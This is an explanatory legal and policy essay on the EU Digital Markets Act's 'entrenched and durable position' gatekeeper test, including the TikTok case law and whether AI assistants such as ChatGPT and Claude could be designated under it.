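# The EU Digital Markets Act's "entrenched and durable position" test and frontier AI companies

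## What the test requires and how it is proved

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a 2022 European Union law that puts special duties on a few very large digital companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates these companies as "gatekeepers". For instance, a gatekeeper must not rank its own products above those of rivals or combine personal data from several of its services without the user's consent. Fines for breaches can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission (2026), there were seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Meta and Microsoft. Together they had 23 services under supervision.

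The duties apply to particular services. The Act lists ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, operating systems, web browsers and virtual assistants, and only a company that provides one of them can become a gatekeeper. Apple is a gatekeeper for its iPhone operating system and its App Store, but not for its messaging service iMessage.

Article 3(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets three conditions, all of which a company must meet. Point (a) requires a significant impact on the EU's internal market. Point (b) requires that the company provide a core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach their customers. Point (c) requires either that the company already have "an entrenched and durable position, in its operations", or that it will foreseeably gain one in the near future. Companies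 that qualify under the second alternative, the foreseeability limb, have lighter duties.

### What "entrenched and durable" means

The Act defines neither "entrenched" nor "durable". The closest guidance is in recital 21, under which a company has an entrenched and durable position notably where the contestability of that position is limited. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They create no duties, but courts rely on them to interpret the articles.) Recital 32 ties contestability to other companies' ability to overcome barriers to entry and expansion and to challenge the gatekeeper on the merits of their products. Under recital 21, contestability is probably limited where a company has served a very high number of business users and end users, in at least three member states, for at least three years.

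The EU's General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions, interpreted the phrase "entrenched and durable position" in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), its first judgment on a designation. It read the phrase as covering both low contestability and stability over time. It also agreed with the Commission that a position need not be "unassailable". Some contestability is therefore compatible with entrenchment, but the court left open how much.

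The "entrenched and durable position" test looks similar to "dominance", the degree of market power at which the ban on abusive conduct in Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union begins to apply. To prove dominance, an authority defines a market and shows that one company has substantial power in it. The EU legislators deliberately chose a different term, and recital 5 makes plain that they wanted to reach gatekeepers that are not necessarily dominant. The Commission's decisions are consistent with that aim. Bostoen and Monti (2025) reviewed the first 34 designation decisions in *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act*, an article in the *Journal of Antitrust Enforcement*. They point out that the Commission designated Apple's browser Safari with about 20 per cent of web page views, and that it designated TikTok, Facebook, Instagram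 and LinkedIn in the same category, social networks. In competition law, several companies cannot each hold significant power in one market unless an authority finds them collectively dominant.

Point (c) is harder to distinguish from the gateway condition in point (b), because user numbers and lock-in (the costs or habits that keep users from switching) are evidence for both. Point (b) concerns whether businesses need the service to reach people, while point (c) concerns whether rivals could take the service's position away and how long it has lasted. In principle, a service can satisfy one and fail the other. For example, an app that everybody joined this spring may be indispensable to advertisers by the summer and still be easy for a newer app to displace.

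### Proof by numbers

The three conditions are ordinarily established through presumptions in Article 3(2). In the table, end users are the people who receive a service, and business users are those who use it to offer goods or services to end users.

| Condition in Article 3(1) | The presumption in Article 3(2) applies when the company has |
|---|---|
| (a) Significant impact on the internal market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion or more in every one of the past three financial years, or a market capitalisation (or equivalent fair market value) averaging at least €75 billion over the past financial year; and the same core platform service in at least three member states |
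| (b) Important gateway | At least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| (c) Entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds from point (b) in each of the last three financial years |

A company that crosses all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it.

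The last row of the table is the gateway count taken over three consecutive years. It does not measure competitors, switching costs or barriers to entry. This makes designation fast, but it also means the presumption covers a company that has been large for three years in a highly competitive field. It would miss a company that went from nothing to 100 million European users in eighteen months, however hard that company might be to dislodge.

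The valuation threshold in the first row can bring in companies that earn little in Europe. ByteDance had less than €7.5 billion in EU turnover but met the threshold through its estimated fair market value. The Commission treated the low turnover as irrelevant. The General Court called that an error of law, because low EU turnover can in principle help show that a company lacks a significant impact, but the error did not change the result. The valuation covers the whole corporate group. Bostoen and Monti report that when the Commission assessed the social network X, it counted all the companies under Elon Musk's control as one undertaking, including SpaceX, Neuralink and the AI developer X.AI.

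### Rebuttal

Under Article 3(5), a company above the thresholds can argue that, exceptionally, it does not meet one of the conditions. The burden is on the company, which must submit, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that "manifestly call into question" the presumption. The Commission may immediately reject arguments that fall short of this standard. Otherwise it opens a market investigation, although in the clearest cases it has accepted the rebuttal without one.

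The General Court held that a company's rebuttal must show a "high degree of plausibility"; raising doubts is not enough. Recital 23 excludes arguments about market definition and efficiencies, and focuses on matters close to the thresholds, such as how far the company exceeds them, for how many years, and how large the service is within its category. The court also allowed qualitative evidence, but only if it relates directly to the presumption being challenged. A company must file each argument under the condition it concerns, and it cannot bring new evidence to court later.

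ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and on 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises that court, gave an opinion that largely endorses this standard. The competition-law scholar Schrepel (2026) reports in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi would require "genuinely compelling" arguments and would oblige the Commission to open an investigation once a company has produced them. Schrepel objects that this inverts Article 102, under which the authority carries the burden of proof and a company may put evidence before the General Court for the first time. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the judgment under appeal. Schrepel attributes the inversion to the Act's design rather than to a mistake in the opinion. That seems right, because the presumption would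 save little time if ordinary doubts could defeat it.

### TikTok as challenger

ByteDance's case is the one in which a company directly contested point (c). ByteDance had launched TikTok in the EU in its current form in August 2018, five years before its designation in September 2023. TikTok had more than 45 million end users in the EU in both 2020 and 2021, and 125 million in 2022. ByteDance did not dispute that it met every threshold. It argued that its position was neither entrenched nor durable because TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Alphabet, and that a challenger cannot be a gatekeeper.

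ByteDance's main evidence was that Meta had launched Reels and Alphabet had launched Shorts, both of which copied TikTok's short-video format and had grown quickly, by ByteDance's account faster than TikTok. The General Court answered that TikTok had kept growing regardless, and that competition from other gatekeepers carries little weight under the DMA, whose main purpose is to let companies that are not gatekeepers mount a challenge. Under recital 32, contestability can be limited even where a category has more than one gatekeeper.

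This second answer matters for any field in which the strongest rivals are Google, Microsoft or Meta, since their success does not show that a position is contestable. It also leaves unclear why Alphabet counts as a gatekeeper in TikTok's own category. The judges treated both Alphabet and Meta that way in this passage, but elsewhere in the judgment they noted that the Commission had designated Alphabet's YouTube as a video-sharing platform, not a social network.

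ByteDance also pointed to churn, the rate at which advertisers and end users left for other platforms. The General Court replied that new arrivals had offset or outnumbered the departures, which tended to show that the position was entrenched. A sceptic could fairly object that growth is good evidence of scale but weaker evidence that rivals face barriers, because a platform that keeps replacing the users it loses could still empty out when a better one appears.

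The Commission and the General Court both rejected ByteDance's argument that TikTok was a challenger rather than a gatekeeper, but for different reasons. The Commission said a company can be both at once. The General Court found that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but had then rapidly consolidated its position, reaching about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram. Bostoen and Monti note this difference and the policy concern behind ByteDance's argument. Designation may hold back the companies that make a market contestable, because it brings compliance costs and limits on data use that the incumbents did not face while they were growing. Neither the Commission nor the court would weigh this effect, because it does not bear directly on the conditions for designation.

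Two further points failed because of how ByteDance had presented them. It said at the hearing that companies other than gatekeepers had also contested its position, but the chart it relied on was new and gave only the years in which imitators had launched, not their size. Some of the same data had been in the notification, but ByteDance had filed them under the gateway condition, and the General Court refused to count them towards entrenchment. ByteDance also claimed that TikTok had no ecosystem and no lock-in. Here the court did reuse material from the gateway condition, dismissing the claim under point (c) by referring back to its reasoning on point (b). The judgment therefore contains no separate analysis of lock-in as a source of entrenchment, which is odd because lock-in is one of the more obvious reasons a position might last.

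Under point (b), the judges wrote that using several platforms at once ("multi-homing") does not rule out dependence. Some creators work mainly on TikTok and use other networks to advertise their presence there, and some groups of users, particularly the young, spend far more time on it than elsewhere. Bostoen and Monti find this hard to accept where multi-homing is significant on both sides of a platform. They suggest that TikTok's rise could also be read as evidence that social networking is a contestable category and needs no designation.

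The same dispute returned on appeal, at a hearing before fifteen judges on 12 May 2026. *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026) reports that ByteDance's lawyer said 70 to 80 per cent of TikTok users also use several other platforms. The Commission's lawyer answered that lock-in can exist alongside some multi-homing, for example where specific groups depend on TikTok. Courthouse News reported that the Commission also argued that TikTok's explosive growth was exactly what the law was meant to address, because legislators wanted to act before platforms became untouchable.

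Part of ByteDance's appeal challenges the General Court's reading of point (c). According to the official notice, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 26 September 2024 by Bytedance Ltd* (2024), ByteDance argues that the General Court in effect required rivals to displace TikTok before it would call the position contestable, wrongly insisted on challenges from non-gatekeepers, and ignored pressure from a gatekeeper active in a different category. Advocate General Biondi proposed dismissing the appeal, but Schrepel notes that the Court had not asked for an opinion on this part. The Court of Justice had not ruled by early December 2026, and the General Court's reading of "entrenched and durable" stands until it does.

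### Designation below the thresholds

The other route is Article 3(8). The Commission can designate a company that misses one or more of the thresholds if a market investigation, which it aims to finish within twelve months, shows that the company meets all three conditions anyway. Here the Commission has to make the case itself. It takes into account some or all of these elements, as far as they are relevant:

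- (a) the company's size, including turnover and market capitalisation, its operations and its position;
- (b) the numbers of business users and end users;
- (c) network effects, by which a service gains value as more people use it, and advantages that come from data;
- (d) effects of scale and scope, including those from activities outside the EU;
- (e) lock-in of business users or end users, including switching costs and behavioural biases that discourage switching or multi-homing;
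- (f) a conglomerate structure or vertical integration, which may let the company cross-subsidise, combine data or carry its strength from one service into another;
- (g) other structural features of the business or the service.

The Commission must also consider how these elements will foreseeably develop, including any planned mergers. Elements (c) to (f) bear most directly on entrenchment, since each describes a reason a newcomer with a good product might still fail. Elements (a) and (b) mainly concern impact and gateway status, although user numbers that remain high year after year are also evidence of durability.

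The Commission first designated a service by this route in April 2024, when it added iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, to Apple's list. iPadOS did not meet the user thresholds for points (b) and (c). Bostoen and Monti set out the Commission's reasons for designating it anyway. Its end-user numbers had grown between 2020 and 2022, and were similar to Android's and far above those of Fire OS, Amazon's tablet system. The iPad and Android each offered between 1 and 1.5 million apps, while Amazon offered fewer than a million. One developer in three earned 80 per cent of its tablet-app revenue through the iPad, and iPad owners spent 2.5 times as much on in-app purchases as Android users did.

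The decision's discussion of entrenchment concerns the cost of developing apps. Each tablet system needs its own software, and most developers who answered the Commission offered their apps on no more than two systems, choosing the lucrative ones. More apps drew more buyers to those tablets, and the market tipped to Apple and Android. Microsoft and Amazon could not enter at scale because their tablets lacked apps. Apple added to the lock-in by making it easy to adapt an iPhone app for the iPad. This explains why rivals could not break in, which the presumption does not do.

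The iPad decision is a limited precedent, and Bostoen and Monti warn against generalising from one case. Apple was already a gatekeeper for the iPhone's operating system, so its ecosystem was well documented, and the iPad had been on sale since 2010. The Commission would have much less evidence about a young company with one product. It has since opened investigations of the same type into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, which are also existing gatekeepers.

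### The refusals

By the time of Bostoen and Monti's review, the Commission had designated 24 services and declined to designate ten. Bostoen and Monti describe the gateway condition as the main point of dispute, and successful rebuttals usually relied on a service having little usage compared with the category leader. Microsoft's search engine Bing had enough monthly users to trigger the presumption, but accounted for 3.6 per cent of search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search. Microsoft's browser Edge had a 5.8 per cent share, was a tenth of the size of Google's Chrome, and ran on Google's browser engine. Adding an AI assistant, Bing Chat, had not raised its usage much. Apple's iMessage had few users compared with Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger, and its version for businesses had hardly any. Bostoen and Monti infer that a share below 10 per cent more or less protects a service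 from designation.

The Commission's other refusals had the same legal basis, though the facts differed. Gmail and Outlook were large enough, but email runs on open standards, so a business can reach a Gmail user from any other provider. After an investigation, the Commission accepted that X was not an important gateway despite its user numbers. It accepted X's rebuttal for advertising without an investigation. In February 2026 it declined to designate Apple Ads, again because the service was not an important gateway. Even when the Commission first removed a service from the list, Facebook Marketplace in 2025, it did so because the service's business users had fallen below 10,000.

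The courts have had few occasions to go further. The browser maker Opera challenged the refusal to designate Edge and lost in the General Court in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). Apple's challenge, which the same court dismissed in July, depended on whether the versions of the App Store for different devices form one service (Xinhua, 2026, *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act*). The judges found Apple's legal actions over iMessage inadmissible.

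The Commission has therefore seldom had to decide a case on point (c) alone. As Bostoen and Monti observe, most of the services at issue had been around for years, so their owners rarely contested it. The conditions are also cumulative, so a company that successfully contests point (b) avoids designation, and the Commission need not consider point (c). Bing had been running since 2009, well past the three years, but the Commission did not need to decide whether a search engine with 3.6 per cent of the activity can hold an entrenched position.

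## Whether AI models and assistants are services the Act covers

A company can be a gatekeeper only if it provides one of the ten core platform services, so that question must be settled before the entrenchment test can apply. The list of services in Article 2(2) does not mention AI or foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers use to build many applications. A company could therefore have a position in AI that no rival can threaten and still fall outside the Act because what it sells is not on the list.

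The foreseeability limb does not fill this gap. As the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE, 2026) points out in *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, the Commission may consider a position that a company has yet to gain, but only in a service the Act already lists. The duties for a designated service also apply to AI features inside it. Coverage is harder to settle for stand-alone products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

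### The candidate categories

Products called "AI assistants" work quite differently, and how the Act applies to each depends on what it does. The table applies three of the Act's categories to four products: a chatbot that answers only from what its model learned in training ("from memory"), a chatbot that also searches the web, an agent that books and buys things for its user, and a model that a developer sells to other companies through a programming interface (API). The entries are interpretations of the definitions, not rulings.

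| Product | Virtual assistant | Online search engine | Cloud computing service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering from memory | Probably not | No | Unlikely |
| Chatbot that searches the web | Arguable | Yes | Unlikely |
| Agent that books and buys | Yes | Only for its web searches | Unlikely |
| Model sold through an API | Not by itself | Not by itself | Arguable |

Under Article 2(12), a virtual assistant is software that can process "demands, tasks or questions", whether spoken, written or gestured, and that on this basis "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". Every chatbot meets the first part of this definition. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri also meet the second part, because they can play a song from a music service or switch on a lamp. A chatbot that explains the French Revolution from memory does not, because it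 gives no access to other services or devices. An agent that reserves a table through a restaurant's booking service clearly meets both parts, and ICLE describes ChatGPT moving in this direction, with built-in apps that let users find and buy products without leaving the conversation.

Web search falls between these cases. A chatbot that links to a newspaper's website gives access to that site, which may well be an "other service". But on that reading every search engine would also be a virtual assistant, and the Act lists the two separately.

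The definition of "ranking" elsewhere in Article 2 suggests that the wording can cover agents. It mentions virtual assistants by name and applies even where the provider presents only one result, so an assistant that recommends a single hotel is ranking hotels.

The Act takes its definition of a search engine from a 2019 regulation on how online platforms treat businesses. The definition covers a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject. A chatbot searches websites only if it has live web access. Writing out an answer instead of listing links does not exclude it, because Article 2(23) counts "a direct answer" as a search result.

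The Commission has already leaned towards treating AI chatbots that provide search as search engines, in a case about Google. Article 6(11) requires Google to share data from its search engine with competing search engines, and in January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how. The staff document accompanying the Commission's April 2026 review of the Act describes AI chatbots that provide search as possible recipients of this data. A chatbot that qualifies as a search engine for this purpose would presumably also qualify as one for designation.

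The Act takes its definition of cloud computing from a 2016 directive on network security, which covers digital services that give access to a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are the obvious examples. The Commission said in June 2026 that both should fall under the Act, according to *Amazon and Microsoft Cloud Businesses Could Face Greater EU Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026), and *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported a draft decision to designate them. A model sold through an API partly resembles these services, because the customer sends in text, the developer's servers run the model, and capacity grows with demand. But the customer is paying for what the model produces, not for the use of computers, and many independent AI developers rent their own computing from the big cloud companies.

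Even if an API did count as cloud computing, designating a developer under the Act's quantitative thresholds would be awkward, because it is unclear who counts as a user. Someone who chats with a bank's helpdesk may not know whose model runs it, and it is not obvious whether that person "uses" the developer's service. Cloud companies have had the same problem. None of the big ones notified the Commission in 2023 because, by their own account, they did not meet the thresholds. Respondents to the Commission's consultation blamed the definitions of business users and end users.

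An AI company can also provide a listed service even if its assistant is not one. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are web browsers, a category the Act has always included. But the browser itself would have to be an important gateway, and the chatbot's popularity would not make it one.

### ChatGPT as a search engine under another law

The Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content and other risks from online services, but not under the DMA. It designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* explains that the service had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, which include assessing and reducing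 risks to minors, elections and public security.

The DSA also defines a search engine by its ability to search "in principle, all websites". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say they made this argument in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access. They report that since 2024 the Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, have both treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the conversational part.

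The DSA and the DMA are easy to confuse here because 45 million monthly users is also the DMA's threshold for end users. Under the DSA, the Commission needs only that count, and does not have to find any business users, look back over three years, or consider whether a rival could replace the service. The designation is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT's search function is a search engine, but not evidence that OpenAI's position is entrenched.

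### What the category changes

Classification also affects the result of the entrenchment test. On a natural reading, the three years required for the presumption under point (c) exclude years when a chatbot only answered from its training data, however many people used it, because it was not yet a core platform service. ChatGPT's three years as a search engine would then start when it began searching the web. Its three years as a virtual assistant would start only when it began opening other services for users, which could be considerably later.

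The category also determines which products the Commission uses for comparison. The Commission did not designate Bing because it was very small compared with Google Search, and OpenAI could try the same argument if ChatGPT were treated as a search engine. The comparison would help OpenAI less if ChatGPT were treated as a virtual assistant, because its rivals would then be products such as Siri, Alexa and Google's Gemini. The category might also change which users count, since people who never trigger a web search are arguably not using a search engine.

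Some duties also depend on the category of service. Only a gatekeeper for search has to share search data with competitors. Online advertising is a core platform service only if the same company also provides one of the other nine types, so the Act could cover an AI developer's advertising business only if it also covered one of the developer's other products.

### Proposals to close the gap

Yasar, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act*, proposed adding generative AI to the Act's list of core platform services. They argued that OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to the public but also acts as a platform between companies and their customers when it lets other organisations build its models into their own products through its API. They expected advantages in computing power, data and early entry to lead to entrenched positions, as had happened in other digital markets.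 For example, a popular assistant collects more feedback from its users, which its developer can use to improve it.

Yasar and colleagues also checked whether the Act's existing duties would make sense for an AI gatekeeper, and found that several would. Article 6(2) would stop a model developer from using data generated by the companies that build on its model in order to compete with them. Article 5(7) would stop it from forcing those companies to use its own payment or identification service. They do not define the new category, and the definition would affect which companies the Act covers. If a developer sells mainly to software companies, a category for chatbots might miss most of its business, while a category for foundation models would cover it.

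The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, responded to the Commission's 2026 review by calling for dominant AI assistants and agents to be designated immediately as virtual assistants, a category the Act already lists. It also called for a formal investigation into whether the Act needs new categories, such as foundation models. It wants AI-specific rules against restricting access to models, setting discriminatory API terms, and tying AI products to other services.

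"Immediate" is optimistic, because an assistant that misses the thresholds would need a market investigation first, however dominant it looks. The institute objects to existing gatekeepers' growing power in AI, so OpenAI and Anthropic may not be its main targets.

ICLE accepts that the Act has a gap for stand-alone AI but doubts that adding to its list of services is the right way to fill it. Some scholars, it says, want to reopen the legislation, while others think "virtual assistant" is already broad enough. ICLE thinks both groups underestimate how different AI is. It argues that new entrants have flourished, that users of a foundation model gain little from other people using it, and that the incumbents' data has not given them a decisive lead. ICLE would prefer a separate competition framework for AI and warns that listing AI services before the market has settled could discourage experiments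 with new products.

ICLE's best point is that many of the Act's duties exist to stop a company from favouring its own services over those of businesses that depend on it, and an AI developer with no shop, hotel-booking site or app store of its own has less to favour. Its economic argument is weaker on which services the Act should list, because the Act defines a virtual assistant by what the software does, regardless of network effects. If competition among assistants is as lively as ICLE believes, that is a reason to find that a company fails the entrenchment test rather than to keep AI assistants out of the category. Listing a service also imposes no duties until the Commission designates a provider, although the prospect of designation could affect how companies plan. ICLE itself concedes that the Act's logic of intervening before positions harden supports extending it to new AI companies.

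### Adding a service to the list

The formal way to extend the list of services begins with a market investigation under Article 19, in which the Commission examines whether the Act should cover further services or practices and then publishes a report. The Commission can then update some of the existing duties itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Changing the list of services requires an amendment to the Act, because the list determines which companies the Act can reach. The Commission must propose the amendment, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must both adopt it.

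Adding a category would be slow. The Commission has given itself 18 months for the Article 19 investigation into cloud computing that it opened in November 2025, and the DMA itself took 21 months from proposal to signature. At that pace, if an investigation into AI began in December 2026, a new category would join the list in early 2030, and designation would come later. A short amendment might pass faster, or legislators might use it to reopen the rest of the Act. Either way, the delay is a strong practical reason for the Commission to try the existing categories first.

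### The Commission's position since 2024

The Commission's early statements treated AI mainly as something gatekeepers add to their existing services. The DMA High-Level Group, which the Commission chairs, brings together European regulators for telecoms, data protection, competition, consumer protection and media. Its *High-Level Group for the Digital Markets Act Public Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued in May, states that the Act's duties apply to AI systems embedded in designated services. The group saw a "window of contestability" in which new companies could emerge, and warned that AI might either entrench the existing gatekeepers or create new ones. It did not explain how the Act would cover new gatekeepers. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission's similar view that "AI is covered where it is embedded in designated core platform services".

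The DMA High-Level Group was more open about the uncertainty in its *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in December 2025, which acknowledges a need to clarify how far the Act in its current form covers AI services. The paper notes that an AI component may be part of an existing core platform service or a distinct service. It also reports a suggestion to treat AI as a general-purpose technology found across digital markets, because its use is not limited to one category of service. This approach would count against creating a single new service category for AI.

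In August 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on AI as part of its first review of the Act. Its staff document sorts the responses into three groups. Many respondents wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules, above all those giving outside AI services access to gatekeepers' operating systems and data. A large number wanted changes to the Act. Some wanted a new category covering AI models and chatbots, and others wanted the definition of search engines to expressly include AI services. A few suggestions would require companies to hand over model parameters and users' chat histories. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and their allies, called for caution, arguing that competition was strong and the services were still new.

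The European Commission sided with the first group in its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published on 28 April. It found the Act fit for purpose, proposed no amendment and left the list unchanged, but promised to assess further whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants. The Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers on the findings, says the Commission asks whether an AI service is an integral part of a designated service, and so already covered, or a distinct service that may need its own designation. Virtual assistants are the only category the document mentions for distinct services.

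No virtual assistant has been designated since the Act began to apply. According to the staff document, no company had notified one that met the thresholds, although some respondents wanted the Commission to designate Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant. The document leaves the Article 19 route open as an alternative. It also says the Commission is watching AI closely because several layers of the industry show strong economies of scale, network effects, vertical integration and an ability to connect many businesses with many end users. Those reasons are hard to reconcile with ICLE's account.

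Some respondents to the review also argued that the entrenchment test's three-year look-back is too slow for services that change as fast as AI, and asked for a shorter period. The Commission refused, pointing to its power to designate companies below the thresholds, which means it need not wait three years to act on a young AI service. It added that it had never used the foreseeability limb but was keeping it in mind as it monitored possible candidates.

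Two days after the review, Parliament adopted a resolution that expressed more concern about AI but no more support for changing the list of services the Act covers. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which does not bind the Commission, describes AI search and assistant tools as increasingly becoming new gateways to information, commerce and digital services. Its examples all belong to existing gatekeepers: Google's AI Overviews and Gemini, Siri, Meta's AI in WhatsApp, Amazon's Rufus and Microsoft's Copilot. The resolution treats independent developers as companies to protect from gatekeepers. Parliament advised against reopening the Act's scope unless enforcement gaps or significant market developments clearly justified it.

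The Commission has begun to collect user numbers for AI assistants. *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* (Crofts, 2026), published by the regulatory news service MLex on 4 June 2026, reported that large technology companies were telling EU enforcers how many people use their assistants. It named Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as companies that run such assistants, but did not say which of them had supplied figures. The Commission would need user numbers first to check the thresholds, but they would also be useful in investigating a company below the thresholds. As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 the Commission had neither designated an AI assistant under the DMA nor opened a market investigation into one.

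## Whether independent AI developers hold such a position

If the Commission decides that the Act covers AI assistants, an independent developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic could meet point (c) by having enough users for three years, by holding a position the Commission can prove is entrenched, or by being likely to gain one. OpenAI is the obvious company to test because it is the largest of these developers and must publish some of its European user numbers.

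### ChatGPT's three years

The DSA requires OpenAI to report, every six months, how many people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function in an average month.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures appear in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Brandstätter (2026) reported the 159 million figure in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* when OpenAI published it in late April. OpenAI was still declaring that figure when the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA in August. The latest figure comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

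The DMA counts users by financial year, using the monthly average over most of the year. If OpenAI's financial year is the calendar year, 2024 falls well short because ChatGPT search launched only that October. 2025 qualifies comfortably. Even if nobody had used ChatGPT search outside April to September, the average for the year would be 120.4 × 6 ÷ 12 = 60.2 million, and a rough estimate from all the overlapping periods is 110 million. The same pessimistic method gives at least 92.8 million for 2026. The third qualifying year would be 2027, so the presumption could first arise in January 2028.

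On that basis, allowing time for notification and a decision, the Commission would likely designate OpenAI by early May 2028, or by March if OpenAI notified it immediately. The duties would begin six months after designation.

This date depends on numbers that OpenAI compiled for another law and says should not be used for any other purpose. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the Commission publishes such counts without endorsing the method behind them. The DMA has its own counting rules, which give preference to data from signed-in accounts so that one person with two devices counts once. But a stricter count would change the answer only if it removed more than half the estimated users in 2025, the year with the smallest margin.

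The numbers also cover just ChatGPT's search users, whom Vermeulen and Lemoine call "only a slice" of its European audience. If the Commission counted everyone who used the chatbot, and the total had already passed 45 million in 2024, the three years would end this month. That would mean treating a chatbot that mostly answered without searching the web as a covered service, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions. If ChatGPT instead counted as a virtual assistant only from 2026, the presumption could not arise before January 2029.

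The threshold of 10,000 business users is the most uncertain part of the calculation. For a search engine, the Act counts businesses whose websites are in its index, so a service that searches the whole web should pass easily. But CERRE's *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* (2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that ChatGPT drew on Microsoft's Bing, so OpenAI might argue that the index was not its own. For a virtual assistant, the Act counts developers who offer an application for the assistant or make an existing one accessible through it. An agent can find a shop's website without any such developer. CERRE suggests counting every business an agent calls on, which it concedes is "a bit of a leap", and recommends that the Commission adapt the definition by delegated act before designating anyone.

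Anthropic is probably further than OpenAI from meeting the presumption. At the end of August 2026, the DSA's list of very large search engines included only Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT. Claude's absence does not prove that it has fewer than 45 million European users, because the Commission took most of a year to add ChatGPT after ChatGPT passed that number. But if 2026 were Claude's first year above the threshold, the presumption could not apply to Anthropic until 2029.

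OpenAI could still try to rebut the presumption in 2028, but the precedents are mixed. Rijo reports that Google Search has 364 million declared monthly users in the EU, about twice as many as ChatGPT search now has. TikTok was about half the size of Facebook when the General Court found that it had consolidated its position. But the Commission declined to designate Bing, which has 119 million declared users, because it handled so little of Europe's search activity. A person who asks ChatGPT one question a month and Google two hundred counts as one user of each. OpenAI's best argument might therefore be its share of searches, though it doesn't publish that figure.

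### The case for entrenchment

Until the presumption applies, the Commission would have to show through a market investigation that rivals have limited ability to challenge OpenAI. In July 2025, CERRE called this "a tall order" because AI agents were new and companies were still competing hard for the market.

*Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024) is the Commission's fullest early account of the possible barriers, though as a policy brief by three officials in its competition department, it does not necessarily state the Commission's official position. It draws on about 120 submissions, a workshop and interviews with companies. The officials found a "very dynamic" sector that nevertheless depended on scarce inputs: data, specialised chips, cloud capacity and skilled staff. A leading AI chip cost up to $40,000, and a developer needed thousands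 of them. Licences for high-quality text from publishers were too expensive for start-ups without a rich backer.

The cost of computing still makes it hard to enter at the top of the market. ICLE cites Google's plan, announced in April 2026, to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. But Google owns data centres and chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic obtain much of their computing power through partnerships with larger companies. High computing costs therefore protect OpenAI from small newcomers but not from Google, and they leave it dependent on suppliers that compete with it. These costs can explain why there are few leading developers, but not why any one of them should keep its place.

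Kowalski and colleagues also noted that older digital services such as social networks spend almost nothing to serve one more user, whereas an AI developer pays for computing each time its model answers. They concluded that high running costs, on top of the cost of training, strongly favour large companies. These costs do favour companies with better access to money, but they less clearly favour companies with more users, because a developer with 100 million free users has a much larger bill than a rival with one million.

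User data could give a popular assistant a more lasting advantage, though the officials reported uncertainty about how strong this effect would be. Developers cannot retrain a model continuously, but they can learn from users' corrections and uploaded documents. CERRE distinguishes learning across users, which improves the product for everyone, from learning about one user, which improves it for that person. Learning across users is an advantage of scale because only a developer with many users gets much of it. Any assistant can learn about an individual user, but that user loses the benefit by leaving.

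This second kind of learning is the most convincing source of lock-in. Someone who has told an assistant about their work, family and health for two years would have to start again elsewhere, unless they could take the history with them. This matters much more to a person whose assistant handles their correspondence than to one who just wants a recipe. Lock-in should therefore grow as assistants do more, so it is better evidence of the market's direction than of its current state. Habit may matter just as much, and the Commission could count people who stay with ChatGPT simply because they tried it first.

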